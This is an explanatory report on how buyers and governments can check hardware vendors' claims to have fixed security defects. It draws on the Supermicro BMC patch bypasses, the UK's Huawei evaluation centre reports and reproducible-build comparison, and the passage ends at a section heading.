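# Verifying a hardware vendor's claims to have fixed security defects when access to source code and testing is limited

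## What a vendor claims when it says a defect is fixed

Hardware makers often learn of security defects in products they have already sold, and they fix most of them with software updates. In January 2025 Supermicro, an American maker of server boards, released an update for a defect that let an attacker load malicious software onto the small computer that administers each server. In September, *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025) showed how researchers at the security firm Binarly had bypassed the fix. Four months later, *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) reported that they had also bypassed its replacement, before a further round of fixes held.

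A remediation claim is a vendor's statement that it has corrected a named security defect, or the practice that produced it. Governments, auditors and large customers have to decide whether to believe such statements, usually without seeing all the evidence. This is difficult partly because the word "fixed" combines several claims that need different evidence. Supermicro's first two repairs, for example, blocked the attacks that researchers had reported but left the underlying weakness in place.

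### Basic terms

Engineers write a program as source code, text that a trained person can read. A compiler turns it into a binary, the machine-readable form that the vendor ships and the device runs. Compiling removes comments and most names, so working out what a binary does takes far longer than reading the source. Firmware is software stored in a device to start and control its hardware. Microcode is a lower-level set of instructions inside a processor. The processor's maker can update it, usually with files that it has signed and encrypted.

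The Supermicro case involves a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that administrators use to run a server remotely, even when the main machine is off. SecurityWeek notes in *Patch Bypassed for Supermicro Vulnerability Allowing BMC Hack* that malicious BMC firmware gives an attacker lasting control of the server's operating system as well.

Vendors announce a patch, a change to software already in use, in an advisory. The advisory normally gives the defect's CVE number (its entry in the public catalogue Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) and a severity score from 0 to 10. Neither measures how well the patch works, and both often come from the vendor. Supermicro scored one of its later defects 7.2, assuming that the attacker connects over the network and already has administrator's rights. The catalogue record, MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*,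 also lists a second assessor's score of 8.4, which assumes an attacker on the machine itself with no rights. When researchers find a bypass, meaning a modified attack that works against the patched product, it may get its own CVE number. A customer who tracks only the original number can then miss that the repair failed.

### Seven claims in one

In a hypothetical defect, a BMC accepts login requests over the network. Each request contains a user name and a number giving the name's length in bytes. The login routine copies that many bytes into a 64-byte space in memory without checking that the number is 64 or less. An attacker who sends a 200-byte name therefore overwrites the 136 bytes after that space. If those bytes include the address of the next instruction, the attacker can control what the BMC does.

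The vendor announces a fix. That announcement amounts to seven claims, and any one of them can be true while the next is false:

1. Diagnosis: the vendor has found the true cause. Its engineers correctly trace the problem to the missing check, and then write a bad one. They reject any length above 64, but the program allows negative numbers, so a stated length of −1 passes, and the copying function reads −1 as an enormous positive number.
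2. Removal: the change takes the cause away. A better check now rejects every length outside the range 0 to 64 in the login routine. The password-reset routine, which another team wrote by copying the login code, still has no check.
3. Variants: close relatives of the defect are gone too. The vendor adds the check everywhere. But an over-long name now makes the login routine stop early, before the line that ends the previous user's session, and the attacker gets in as the previous user.
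4. No new harm: the change broke nothing else. The vendor corrects the session error and tests the result well, on its current boards. An older series builds its firmware from a separate copy of the code, which nobody touched.
5. Coverage: every affected product version has the change. Corrected firmware exists for all the boards, and the buyer's 400 servers still run last year's.
6. Installation: the equipment in use runs the corrected version. All 400 servers are up to date. The next product ships with a missing length check in its file-upload routine, because the vendor's coding rules, reviews and tests are what they were.
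7. Process: the vendor has changed the practice that produced the defect. A systemic fix does this for a whole class of defects, where a point fix corrects the one that somebody reported.

Real products have failed in most of these ways. Stone (2022), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, describes a mistake in Apple's iOS similar to the negative-length one. A repair checked a size against a maximum but not a minimum, and attackers later exploited the missing check. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), from the body that supervised the UK's evaluation centre for Huawei equipment, gives another example. British reviewers found source code in a Huawei base station that redefined a length-checked copying function as an unchecked one, so switching to the safe function changed nothing.

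Stone also gives a rough idea of how much attackers rely on incomplete fixes. By 15 June 2022, researchers had disclosed 18 of that year's zero-days (flaws that attackers exploit before the vendor has a patch), and at least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild* (Security Affairs) puts the count for the whole year at 17 of 41. *More than 40% of zero-days in 2022 were variants of previous vulnerabilities* (The Record) adds that more than a fifth of the year's zero-days were variants of flaws that attackers had exploited in 2020 or 2021.

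These figures are shares of exploited flaws, not of patches, so they do not show how often repairs fail. They are good evidence that attackers return to repaired code. Stone also uses "variant" more broadly than the variants claim above, to include original defects that attackers could still reach by another path and defects that later work reintroduced. For example, developers of the browser engine WebKit fixed a bug in 2013 and reintroduced it in 2016, and it turned up in attacks in 2022. A remediation claim therefore holds for a particular version, and a buyer who has confirmed it once may have to confirm it again after the next update.

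A fix can introduce a new problem. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020) records that Huawei introduced an additional major issue while repairing critical vulnerabilities in broadband equipment. Fixing every affected product can also be a large job, even for a willing vendor. In its January 2026 advisory, Supermicro lists corrected firmware for more than a hundred board models under nine different version numbers, warns that some boards need an intermediate version first, and says it is still testing and validating the affected products.

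The gap between releasing a fix and installing it is widest when the fix must pass through several companies to reach users. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, wrote in November 2022 that the upstream vendor had fixed a set of flaws in the Mali graphics chip, but that the fixes had not yet reached Android phones from Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and others. Those phones were all still vulnerable, even though the upstream vendor's claim was true.

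### Five degrees of access

How many of the seven claims an examiner can test depends on what the vendor lets the examiner see. Access comes in roughly five degrees:

- Documents only: the advisory, release notes, the vendor's account of the cause, test summaries and certificates.
- The working device: the examiner can send it requests, including hostile ones, and watch the response.
- The binary: the examiner has the old and new firmware files, and can take them apart and compare them.
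- Source under supervision: the examiner reads the source code in a room that the vendor controls or has approved, and takes no copy away.
- Source with the means to rebuild: the examiner also has the compilers, settings and scripts, and can produce a binary to set beside the shipped one.

The table treats each degree separately. "Disprove" means the examiner can catch a false claim but cannot confirm a true one. "Plausibility" means the examiner can judge only whether the vendor's account makes sense.

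| Claim | Documents only | Working device | Binary | Source, supervised | Source and rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Plausibility | Disprove | Yes, slowly | Yes | Yes |
| Removal | Plausibility | Disprove | Yes, slowly | In the text shown | Yes |
| Variants | Plausibility | Disprove | Partly | In the text shown | Mostly |
| No new harm | Plausibility | Disprove | Partly | In the text shown | Mostly |
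| Coverage | Plausibility | Models in hand | Versions in hand | Versions shown | Versions rebuilt |
| Installation | Plausibility | Units in hand | No | No | No |
| Process | Plausibility | Disprove | Disprove | Partly | Partly |

Testing a device is mostly useful for disproving a claimed fix, because a failed attack shows only that this particular attack fails. A tester who sends the invented BMC a 200-byte name and gets an error may conclude that the defect is fixed even though an attack using −1 still works. Analysing the binary supports stronger conclusions if the examiner has the skill and time. Binarly bypassed the Supermicro patches by analysing the firmware images that customers receive.

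Reading source is far quicker, but reading it in a vendor's reading room doesn't show whether the product was built from it. The HCSEC Oversight Board encountered this problem in 2019, when Huawei's build process was so disordered that British reviewers could not be confident that the code they had read was the code behind the binaries in UK networks. The Board added that proving this link gives no assurance about quality or security, since the source itself may be flawed. Assurance here means justified confidence, based on evidence that someone other than the claimant has examined.

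More access does not help verify every claim. Complete source code and a working compiler don't show which version a buyer's servers are running, and the buyer can look into that without the source. Even full access to one release is not enough to verify the process claim. The Board wanted sustained improvement across multiple versions and products, and held that one good build would give no confidence in a product's long-term security. That caution looks reasonable in hindsight. TechRadar's *UK experts criticise Huawei progress on addressing security issues* quotes the Board's findings for 2020, when Huawei had made sustained progress on problems from earlier reports but reviewers kept finding new ones.

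### Why vendors and governments limit access

Vendors guard source code as a trade secret because a competitor who obtained it could copy years of work. Even a vendor that agrees to a review will attach conditions. Huawei's headquarters had to accredit the UK evaluation centre's new building before the centre could hold all of Huawei's source code there. The British government also required the centre's staff to pass its highest routine level of security vetting, which typically took six months.

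A finished device contains components from many suppliers, whose licences may forbid the vendor from showing their code to outsiders. Much of Huawei's equipment, for instance, ran on a real-time operating system that belonged to another company. With microcode, the obstacle is technical. The update file may be public, but it is encrypted, so a buyer without the key can learn little more from it than from the working device.

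Export controls can hinder a review that both vendor and reviewer want. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to listed companies, and later added Huawei's British subsidiary. The evaluation centre was legally part of that subsidiary, so the listing covered the reviewers too. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported that this had in some cases impeded or delayed the purchase or transfer of evaluation tools and equipment, though it did not disrupt the year's evaluation schedule.

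A vendor may also fear that reviewers will give a foreign government a list of weaknesses in its source code, which the government could exploit. The head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who chaired the Huawei oversight board, also sat on the board of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. A vendor in Huawei's position has to trust the reviewers to pass on what they find. The UK reviewers normally reported each issue to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. But the British side was suspicious of Huawei too, and the rules allowed it to withhold the full details of a nationally significant vulnerability from Huawei until UK operators had assessed and mitigated it, as happened in 2019.

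Cost also limits access, and would do so even without legal and political obstacles. Few buyers could pay for reviews on the scale of the evaluation centre's, and fewer could hire the people to do them. The centre finished 2019 with 39 staff and that year completed 42 product evaluations, four studies of whole networks and a set of special reports. Four British operators were using five versions of a single Huawei 5G base station between them, and the reviewers had to analyse all five.

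### Doubting competence and doubting honesty

A buyer who doubts a vendor's claim to have fixed a defect may doubt the vendor's competence or its honesty. The vendor may believe the claim, but its engineers may have misunderstood the cause or missed a copy of the faulty code. Or the vendor may know that the claim is false, or may want the weakness to stay.

The value of a piece of evidence depends on whether the examiner doubts the vendor's competence or its honesty. If the doubt is about competence, the vendor's own documents are useful, because a clear account of the root cause, with test results, shows whether the engineers understood the defect. A sample of the code is also some evidence about the rest, since an honest vendor doesn't try to keep its mistakes out of the sample. If the doubt is about honesty, the documents are weak evidence and the examiner has to choose the sample. A dishonest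 vendor can show clean source code and ship a product built from different code. It can also build a device that behaves well only when examined, as Volkswagen did with diesel engines that cut their emissions when they detected a test.

The patch itself is also suspect, because it is a software update, and a manufacturer can use updates to change how equipment operates long after the sale. Lysne (2018) makes this point about updates in *The Huawei and Snowden Questions*, a book about verifying equipment from vendors that the buyer does not trust. Lysne's impression, which is not based on a survey, is that information technology experts are about evenly split on whether such verification is possible.

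Britain's NCSC attributed the defects in Huawei's products to poor engineering and did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused them. However, commenting on the redefined copying functions in the base station, the HCSEC Oversight Board suggested that some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". An engineer under pressure to satisfy a coding rule can deceive a reviewer, and quite possibly the engineer's own managers, even if nobody more senior has decided to deceive a customer. A buyer who trusts the company's intentions may therefore still need some of the checks used for a dishonest vendor, starting with whether the shipped binary does what the source appears to do.

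## Supervised source-code review: the UK's Huawei evaluation centre

The British reviewers who found the redefined copying functions worked for a unit of Huawei. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 under an agreement between the company and the British government, which wanted to manage the risk of having Huawei equipment in national telephone and broadband networks. The centre's staff examined Huawei's source code, reported the defects they found, and later checked whether Huawei had repaired them. An oversight board published the results, and each of its reports from 2018 to 2021 covers the previous calendar year. Together they document four years of Huawei's claims to have fixed defects, checked by reviewers with far more access than most buyers will ever get.

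### How the centre worked

Huawei owned the centre and agreed its annual budget. A letter of authority from Huawei delegated control over spending, hiring and procurement to the centre's managing director, and GCHQ led the appointment of senior staff. Recruits worked under escort until they passed their security vetting. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), three recruits failed vetting and the centre removed them. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020, the same number as a year earlier.

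The NCSC had "sole and absolute discretion" to decide which products mattered to national security, but in practice it set priorities with the operators and the centre, partly so that no single operator could take over the programme. An NCSC technical director signed off each year's plan. The NCSC reported that the centre was meeting its target of evaluating every relevant product at least once every two years, but outsiders could not check this. When a member of parliament asked about the risks of evaluating 5G equipment after operators had already deployed it, the government replied that the plan followed the operators' commercial rollout. It added that further details of what the centre had and had not evaluated were commercially sensitive (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Cabinet Office*).

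An evaluation began with a request to Huawei, which had 12 weeks to deliver hardware and 30 days to deliver source code. The products contained too much code for anyone to read in full, so the centre built software tools that scanned all of it and helped analysts decide where to look. Some evaluations covered one product in isolation, while others covered an operator's whole deployment. For the deployment evaluations, the centre kept working replicas of the operators' networks in its building.

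When the analysts found a problem, they assessed its impact and normally informed the British side and Huawei together. Huawei's own engineers wrote the fix. The NCSC or the HCSEC Oversight Board could then ask the centre to assess separately whether the fix had worked. The Board called this time-consuming and challenging because the equipment was so complex. It isn't clear how many of these assessments the centre wrote in 2019, because the Board gives a total of eight but a breakdown that adds up to eleven.

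The government set up the Board in early 2014 after a review by the National Security Adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members included two managers from Huawei's British subsidiary, the head of the evaluation centre, civil servants, and representatives of the operators BT and Vodafone. Members worked by consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if they disagreed.

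The Board's members, including Huawei's, agreed each of the four reports unanimously, so the criticism is hard to dismiss as one side's case. The need for agreement may also have softened the wording, and the Board had undertaken to take account of Huawei's objections about material the company considered commercially sensitive. The findings are still blunt, so any softening must have been limited.

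### What the auditors checked

Huawei paid the wages of the centre's reviewers, which gave them an obvious conflict of interest. To address this, the British government paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit the centre every year. The auditors mainly assessed whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. They looked at budgeting, hiring, procurement, the planning of evaluations, the reporting of results, and the cooperation the centre received from the rest of Huawei.

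The Board agreed that the auditors would not assess the technical ability of the staff or the quality of their testing. The audit also excluded who could enter the building or log in to its computers, and whether the whole arrangement was a sensible way to test equipment for critical networks. The NCSC instead reviewed technical quality every year, and it repeatedly described the centre's expertise as world-class. It had the knowledge to judge the centre's work, but it had also approved the centre's programme and believed that the arrangement was the best way to manage the risk. No report includes an estimate of how many defects the centre missed.

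The auditors found no major concerns, but some of their smaller findings show how a vendor can hamper a review without interfering in its conclusions. In 2019, Huawei was late in meeting five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests, and one of the late software deliveries held up a scheduled review. In 2020, it was late in meeting six of nine hardware requests. The Board said the 2020 delays did not harm the centre's work. Auditors had raised the problem of late deliveries in every report since 2018. They also found three cases in 2019 in which Huawei had received a report before the NCSC or the operators did. All three concerned low-impact issues, and the centre changed its software to prevent a repeat.

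The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes a more worrying problem. During 2020, uncertainty over new telecoms legislation led to "a contractual matter" that in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre analysed. The Board gave no further details, but insisted that no contract or negotiation should unduly constrain the choice. The report also concludes that the centre's independence operated "robustly and effectively", which could still be true of its daily management. For a buyer who doubts the vendor's honesty, though, control over which products are analysed matters more than control over administration.

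### Four years of repairs

In its early years the centre in Banbury worked from incomplete source code. A team at Huawei's headquarters sent it only the code that the team associated with features British operators had bought. The reason was fairly innocent, but reviewers could not see everything that went into the products. Huawei later agreed to deliver the code again in full and finished in 2017, three months ahead of the deadline. The centre observed that every new package contained more code than the one it replaced.

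The table sets out what happened after that. The Board's wording is in quotation marks.

| Year examined | Product evaluations | Improvements the Board credited | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 27 | Fuller source code for products already under review | Processes "continue to fall short of industry good practice" |
| 2018 | 39 | Less duplicated code in a base station | "No material progress" |
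| 2019 | 42 | Most individual faults from earlier quality reports | "Limited progress" |
| 2020 | 24 | Repairs for all the vulnerabilities the centre reported that year | "No overall improvement" |

The fall in evaluations in 2020 was due to the pandemic, since staff could do the sensitive work only inside the secure building.

The number of vulnerabilities the centre found is a poor guide to whether Huawei was improving, because a team that keeps improving its tools will tend to find more faults in code of the same quality. In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, roughly in line with the greater number of products it had examined. In 2019 the number rose significantly. The NCSC attributed this to better work by the centre and to some particularly badly written components. It did not think Huawei's products were getting worse, but said the rise certainly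 didn't indicate any marked improvement.

### What the base-station code contained

Comparing two versions of the same product measures change better. In June 2018 the Board asked the centre to compare versions of the software in Huawei's 4G base station, the equipment that connects mobile phones to the network. Huawei meant the later version to include all its improvements to the way it wrote software, so that version should have been better on average.

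The comparison that the HCSEC Oversight Board published in 2019 includes a study of OpenSSL, a free and widely used encryption library. OpenSSL handles data arriving from the network, so remote attackers may be able to exploit a flaw in it. Its developers regularly publish fixes, and a manufacturer that keeps one current copy only has to apply each fix once. The earlier version of the base-station software contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL from four releases, 304 partial copies from 14 releases, smaller fragments from ten releases, and many files that Huawei had taken from the library and modified.

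The later version had six complete copies and 17 partial ones, so by number of copies Huawei had removed more than 90% of the duplication. But the fragments and modified files were still there, and the code appeared to be vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. A vendor could truthfully report the drop in copies as evidence that it had fixed its management of the library, and a customer who saw only that figure would be badly misled.

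The reviewers also counted calls to functions that copy or format data in memory. Safe versions of these functions take the size of the destination and do not write beyond it. Unsafe versions lack this check, which is why the over-long user name in the invented BMC overwrites the memory next to it. Huawei's own coding standard, mandatory since 2013, prohibited some of the unsafe functions. On a circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources, the centre found more than 600 direct calls to unsafe versions of the general copying function, about 11% of direct calls to any version of that function. The unsafe share was about 22% for functions that copy text and about 9% for functions that format it.

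The reviewers took these counts from the binary, so they describe code that was present in the product. The source code helped explain why the product contained so many unsafe functions despite a rule against them. Besides the lines that replaced a safe function with an unsafe one, the reviewers found others that kept the safe function but disabled its check. The safe function takes two numbers, the space available and the amount to copy, and stops if the amount is larger than the space. Huawei's redefinition supplied the amount to copy as both numbers, so the function compared a number with itself and the check could never fail.

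An auditor who searched the source for forbidden names would have passed these calls. The vendor's own managers might have too, if they measured progress by counting how many unsafe functions their engineers had replaced. The British reviewers had both forms of the program, so they could see the outcome in one and its cause in the other. The later version had fewer unsafe calls, but the number still concerned the Board. It also contained widespread errors in arithmetic on sizes, and in places developers had suppressed warnings from tools that scan code for likely mistakes.

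The British side also learned about Huawei's practices without reading code. During a visit to Shanghai in June 2018, Huawei presented its procedure for managing software from outside suppliers, with some evidence that engineers followed it. The NCSC then picked OpenSSL as a test and had queries run on Huawei's live development database with engineers present. The results showed an unmanageable number of permitted OpenSSL versions, including unsupported ones with known flaws. The procedure Huawei had described did not control what its developers used. The check took one technical day and required no source code. A large customer with enough leverage could ask for something similar.

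### The $2 billion programme

In 2016 the centre reported disorder in Huawei's build systems and source-code records, and Huawei rejected the findings. Later work showed that the problems existed and were common across its product lines. A vendor that disputes such findings can still fix each reported defect, but it has little reason to change what caused them.

By September 2018 the Board had become impatient. It asked Huawei for a plan to repair the development of one product, eventually settling on the 4G base station. The deadline was 19 October, later extended by a week. Most of the document Huawei submitted was a security analysis of the base station's functions, drawn mainly from guidance by the US standards institute NIST. It acknowledged the problems but mainly described Huawei's existing processes and what they were supposed to achieve. Huawei got another four weeks and a meeting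 with the NCSC and the operators. The Board reported no substantive progress and no credible plan for any Huawei product in British use.

Huawei then accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years on transforming how it developed software. The Board welcomed the money but called it "a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". It wanted measurable outcomes, followed by evidence from products. It was cautious because Huawei had made similar, strongly worded commitments since a 2012 white paper, and the Board could see no resulting improvement.

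A year later the NCSC had still not seen a credible plan or a reasonable allocation of the money. By then Huawei had corrected most of the individual faults identified in earlier quality reports, and its 5G equipment was a little better than its 4G equipment. But the centre had found significant vulnerabilities in a product that had already been through the transformation programme. The NCSC said it could not tell whether Huawei had changed its engineering worldwide or had only repaired the products that British reviewers were examining.

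That difficulty affects any long-running review. The vendor learns which products the reviewers examine and which faults they look for, and sensibly puts its effort there. The reviewed products improve, but with each round they become less representative of the rest. The Board also could not settle the question by inspecting the programme directly, because formal oversight of Huawei's global transformation was outside its remit.

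The programme was only in its second year in 2019. Huawei had publicly estimated that the work would take three to five years, and the NCSC's technical director thought five years was broadly in line with a best case. The 2021 report does not explain how the money was being spent. It lists the programme among subjects from previous years and says that forthcoming telecoms legislation should provide a different way to address such long-term risks. The published record ends before 2023, when Huawei expected to finish, and does not show whether the $2 billion produced a systemic fix.

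### The fixed-access case

The most detailed account of a single repair concerns Huawei's fixed-access equipment, which connects homes and businesses to broadband networks. In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in the part accessible from customers' own connections. They were in protocol handlers, the routines that interpret incoming messages, and the NCSC judged this code particularly poor. An old operating system without modern defences made the flaws more serious, and British operators had to take what the Board called extraordinary action to reduce the risk.

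The NCSC required Huawei to patch the vulnerabilities, rewrite the protocol handlers completely, and redesign the product's security. The patch dealt with the flaws that the centre had found. The rewrite was meant to remove flaws that the centre had not found, since code of that quality probably contained more. The redesign would limit the damage if an attacker found another way in.

Huawei delivered the patch within the agreed time, but in the same repair its engineers added a command that switched off the product's defence-in-depth checks, the extra protections meant to stop an attack after one barrier has failed. A device could therefore have the patch installed and its other protections turned off. The NCSC said the change showed a complete lack of security awareness and blamed poor repair processes. The Board does not suggest that anyone intended to create a weakness.

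Huawei changed a significant amount of the code but did not fully replace the handlers, and the work revealed significant problems. At the time of the 2020 report, Huawei had not agreed a date for a full rewrite, though it had promised to redesign the product's security by June that year.

The 2021 report states that Huawei had fixed all the original vulnerabilities. It adds that Huawei rewrote some of the relevant code during 2020 and that the centre re-examined the protocol handler for further vulnerabilities. The report describes progress as in line with expectations, but does not say what the re-examination found, whether Huawei met the June deadline for the redesign, or what happened to the command that disabled the checks.

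Huawei's claim to have fixed the reported flaws was therefore true from 2019 onwards, and the company's advisory or a test of the original attacks would have supported it. But the claim would have been a poor basis for trusting the product. A reviewer with the source code could find a problem like the new command, while a customer testing the patch against the old attacks would probably miss it. The incomplete rewrite was also visible because the NCSC had demanded specific engineering work. If it had asked only for the vulnerabilities to be removed, Huawei could have declared the job finished in 2019.

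### Point fixes without a better process

By the 2021 report, Huawei was doing well on most of its assigned tasks. It had effectively repaired all the vulnerabilities the centre reported during 2020, and had made progress on matching source code to shipped software and on replacing circuit boards that relied on the old operating system. The Board called this sustained progress on "point-issues". But it also reported that the centre's work showed no overall improvement during the year towards the software quality the NCSC expected.

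These findings are compatible, because a vendor can learn to fix the faults reviewers report quickly and competently while still introducing new ones at much the same rate. Each repair benefits the buyer by leaving attackers one fewer vulnerability to use, but the repairs are little evidence of how secure the vendor's next product will be.

However, the published evidence for "no overall improvement" is weaker than the evidence for the earlier judgements. The 2019 report gave counts from two versions of a named product, but the 2021 report has nothing comparable. The centre completed one software quality report in 2020, along with its evaluations, and the Board summarised that report's conclusion in a sentence without publishing the measurements. The Board also acknowledged the effect of the pandemic. The judgement may well be right, given the earlier findings, but readers have to rely largely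 on the NCSC's authority for it.

The NCSC did expect to offer better assurance about Huawei equipment in future, but it based this on the new legislation, not on Huawei's transformation programme. It thought the legislation would improve security across all vendors' products and give the government stronger means of managing risk.

### Huawei's reply

Huawei answered the criticism by arguing that the evaluation process had worked, that the British had found no state interference, and that all vendors should have to meet the same standard.

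In both the 2019 and 2020 reports, the NCSC treated the discovery of so many problems as a sign that the review process was working properly. Huawei also deserves some credit for giving a foreign government this much access and staying in the arrangement while the results were embarrassing. Many vendors have never faced similar scrutiny. But finding faults reliably is evidence of the reviewers' competence, and for several years their reviews had found that Huawei had not corrected its engineering.

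The statement on interference covers only the defects that the British had identified, so it is narrower than Huawei's use of it suggests. The NCSC did not claim to have shown that the products contained no deliberate weakness. It would have struggled to do so, because a planted flaw can look exactly like a careless one, and the reviewers were working through hundreds of careless ones a year. The NCSC also pointed out that a range of attackers could exploit flaws of this kind, which leaves an operator's broadband network at risk even if nobody planted them.

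Huawei's call for a common standard is its best argument. No rival supplier went through the same examination, so the reports give no baseline. If 11% of Huawei's copying calls were unsafe, the figure for a competitor's base station might have been 2% or 20%. Concluding that Britain would have been safer with another vendor's equipment requires other evidence. The problem may also extend beyond Huawei, since the NCSC hoped the new legislation would ensure that such basic faults were not endemic in any vendor's products.

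Even without a baseline from other vendors, the findings undermine Huawei's remediation claims, because most of the important ones compare Huawei with its own earlier code, coding rules or promises. The later base-station software contained publicly known flaws up to 12 years old. Huawei's developers used functions that its coding standard prohibited, and the company rewrote only some of the protocol handlers it had agreed to rewrite. These findings would hold even if every competitor were worse. A baseline would help a government choose between vendors, but it matters much less for judging whether Huawei did what it said.

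### What happened to the centre after 2021

American sanctions changed both the centre and the equipment it examined. The HCSEC Oversight Board reports that on 1 November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, because the US Entity List covered Huawei's British subsidiary. The new company was not on the list, though Huawei still ultimately owned it. Huawei had also begun replacing American components in its products with parts from other designers. The centre's first examination of these products, in late 2019, suggested that it would need much more hardware analysis to reach the same confidence, so it might cover fewer products.

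In July 2020, after the United States tightened its rules again, the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because the new rules would affect its own and the centre's ability to provide enough assurance about those products. The government announced that operators must remove Huawei equipment from British 5G networks by 2027. The Board expected that operators would submit far fewer new products for evaluation.

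The oversight reports stop in 2021. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* repeats the Telegraph's claim that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, decided to shelve the next one. The article adds that work continued in Banbury, but that it was unclear whether the centre was still producing reports for the Board.

Company records show that the organisation still exists as a registered company. A 2024 copy of the register, Companies House's *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, lists the firm as active at its Banbury address, with accounts up to the end of 2022. CorpSignals' *Cyber Security Evaluations Limited*, a business directory entry, still listed it as active in 2026. Another directory entry, Endole's *Huawei Technologies UK Co Ltd*, shows that the firm shares directors with Huawei's main British company. These records don't establish that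 anyone in Banbury is still reviewing source code. Even if someone is, the public can no longer check whether Huawei's repairs held in equipment that is still in service.

### Narrower forms of access

Few governments could repeat the British arrangement, because it depended on a vendor that badly wanted to stay in the market and a national agency with the expertise to direct the work. Most source-code reviews are more limited, and the centre's history gives some idea of what they lose as a result.

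Several large vendors run transparency centres, where customers and officials can inspect source code on the vendor's premises. A visit may be enough to check one repair. The reviewer can read the changed routine, see whether it addresses the cause, and search for copies of the old mistake. A reviewer would probably find the missing check in the invented BMC's password-reset routine in an afternoon. But the British reviewers needed years, their own scanning tools and replicas of operators' networks to find much of what they found. A short visit, using the vendor's tools and only the files the vendor chose, can't support a conclusion about the whole product, and a visitor who finds nothing may only have run out of time.

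A large customer can do better by concentrating on one component. Google reviewed AMD's secure processor in 2022 and Intel's TDX in 2023. The secure processor is a small processor inside AMD's chips that handles start-up and encryption keys, and TDX is an Intel feature meant to protect a customer's data from the company running the server. Google rents out computers that use both makers' chips, so it had its own reasons to look for faults, and it employs people who are good at finding them. For a buyer without those resources, a review by such a customer is likely to be more useful than one by a consultant the vendor hired. The review still covers only one component at one time, so later updates need to be checked again, and it reveals little about how the vendor develops its other products.

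Governments can also demand source code as a condition of doing business, and India has sought it. A legal demand avoids the need to negotiate, but the state then needs people to examine the code. The British centre kept up with its planned work, but it had about 40 staff for a single vendor. Compulsion also gives the vendor more reason to fear handing over a list of weaknesses, especially if the government doesn't have to report what it finds. The state must also check that it has received all the code. The British centre's first attempt to match Huawei's source code to the shipped software, in 2011, failed because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the code.

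## Matching the reviewed source code to the shipped software

A review of source code is evidence about a device only if the vendor compiled that source into the binary the device runs. The two can differ even when the vendor is honest, because a company with untidy records can lose track of which files went into a release. The reviewers in Banbury first tried to match Huawei's source code to its shipped binaries in 2011, and were still working on it in 2020.

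### Rebuilding a binary

The usual method is to compile the reviewed source again and compare the result with the product:

1. Fix the source. The vendor identifies the exact revision behind the release, including code from other suppliers, and the reviewer keeps that copy unchanged.
2. Fix the tools. The reviewer installs the same versions of the compiler, libraries and scripts, with the same settings.
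3. Fix the environment. The reviewer starts with a clean machine and matches the vendor's folder names, clock and language settings.
4. Build twice, on separate machines. If the reviewer's own two binaries differ, the process is unstable, and a mismatch with the vendor's binary may be innocent.
5. Compare hashes. A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and nobody has a practical way to make two different files share one. If the rebuilt and shipped binaries have the same hash, they are identical and the work is done.
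6. Explain any differences. Hashes don't show where two files differ, so the reviewer unpacks both, finds the cause of each difference, removes it if possible and builds again.

The shipped binary should come from the channel that ordinary customers use, or from a device in service, because a vendor that supplies a copy for the test could supply one that differs from what customers receive.

Most mismatches have ordinary causes. Many build tools write the current time into the binary. Some record the full path of each source file, so a build in one engineer's folder differs from a build in another's. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of protected areas inside processors, also lists file order as a cause, because two computers may list the same folder's files in different orders and the compiler then processes them in that order. *Lila* (2026) notes that some compilers produce different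 output from identical input. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) mentions two aids for these problems: diffoscope, which unpacks two files and compares their contents, and SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a setting that replaces the current time with a fixed one.

A reviewer who builds the firmware from the reviewed source code cannot reproduce the vendor's digital signature without the vendor's secret key. The reviewer therefore removes the signature from the shipped file, compares the rest with the new build, and uses the vendor's public key to check that the signature is valid for those contents.

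### Two differences in one file

Suppose the maker of the invented BMC releases firmware with a corrected length check, and a reviewer rebuilds it. The two files are the same size, but their hashes don't match. The reviewer compares them and finds two places where the contents differ.

One difference is in a four-byte field near the start of the file, which holds 1,772,355,600 in the shipped version and 1,772,632,800 in the rebuilt one. Read as seconds since the start of 1970, these are 9 a.m. on 1 March 2026 and 2 p.m. on 4 March, the times of the two builds. The reviewer sets the clock to the earlier time and builds again, and the difference disappears. The reviewer also confirms that the firmware only displays this number on an information page, so the difference is harmless.

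The other difference is a single bit in the login routine, in the instruction that acts on the comparison between the name's length and 64. In the rebuilt file, the instruction treats the length as a number that cannot be negative, so a stated length of −1 counts as 4,294,967,295 and the routine rejects it. In the shipped file, the changed bit makes the instruction treat the length as a number that can be negative, so −1 counts as less than 64 and the attack works.

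Changing the clock or the folder does not remove this difference. An engineer may have built the release from the earlier, faulty repair, or somebody may have altered it on purpose. The comparison cannot show which happened, but either way the reviewed source is not the source of the product. This difference is also far smaller than the harmless one, so a reviewer cannot dismiss a mismatch just because it is small.

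### Identical or equivalent

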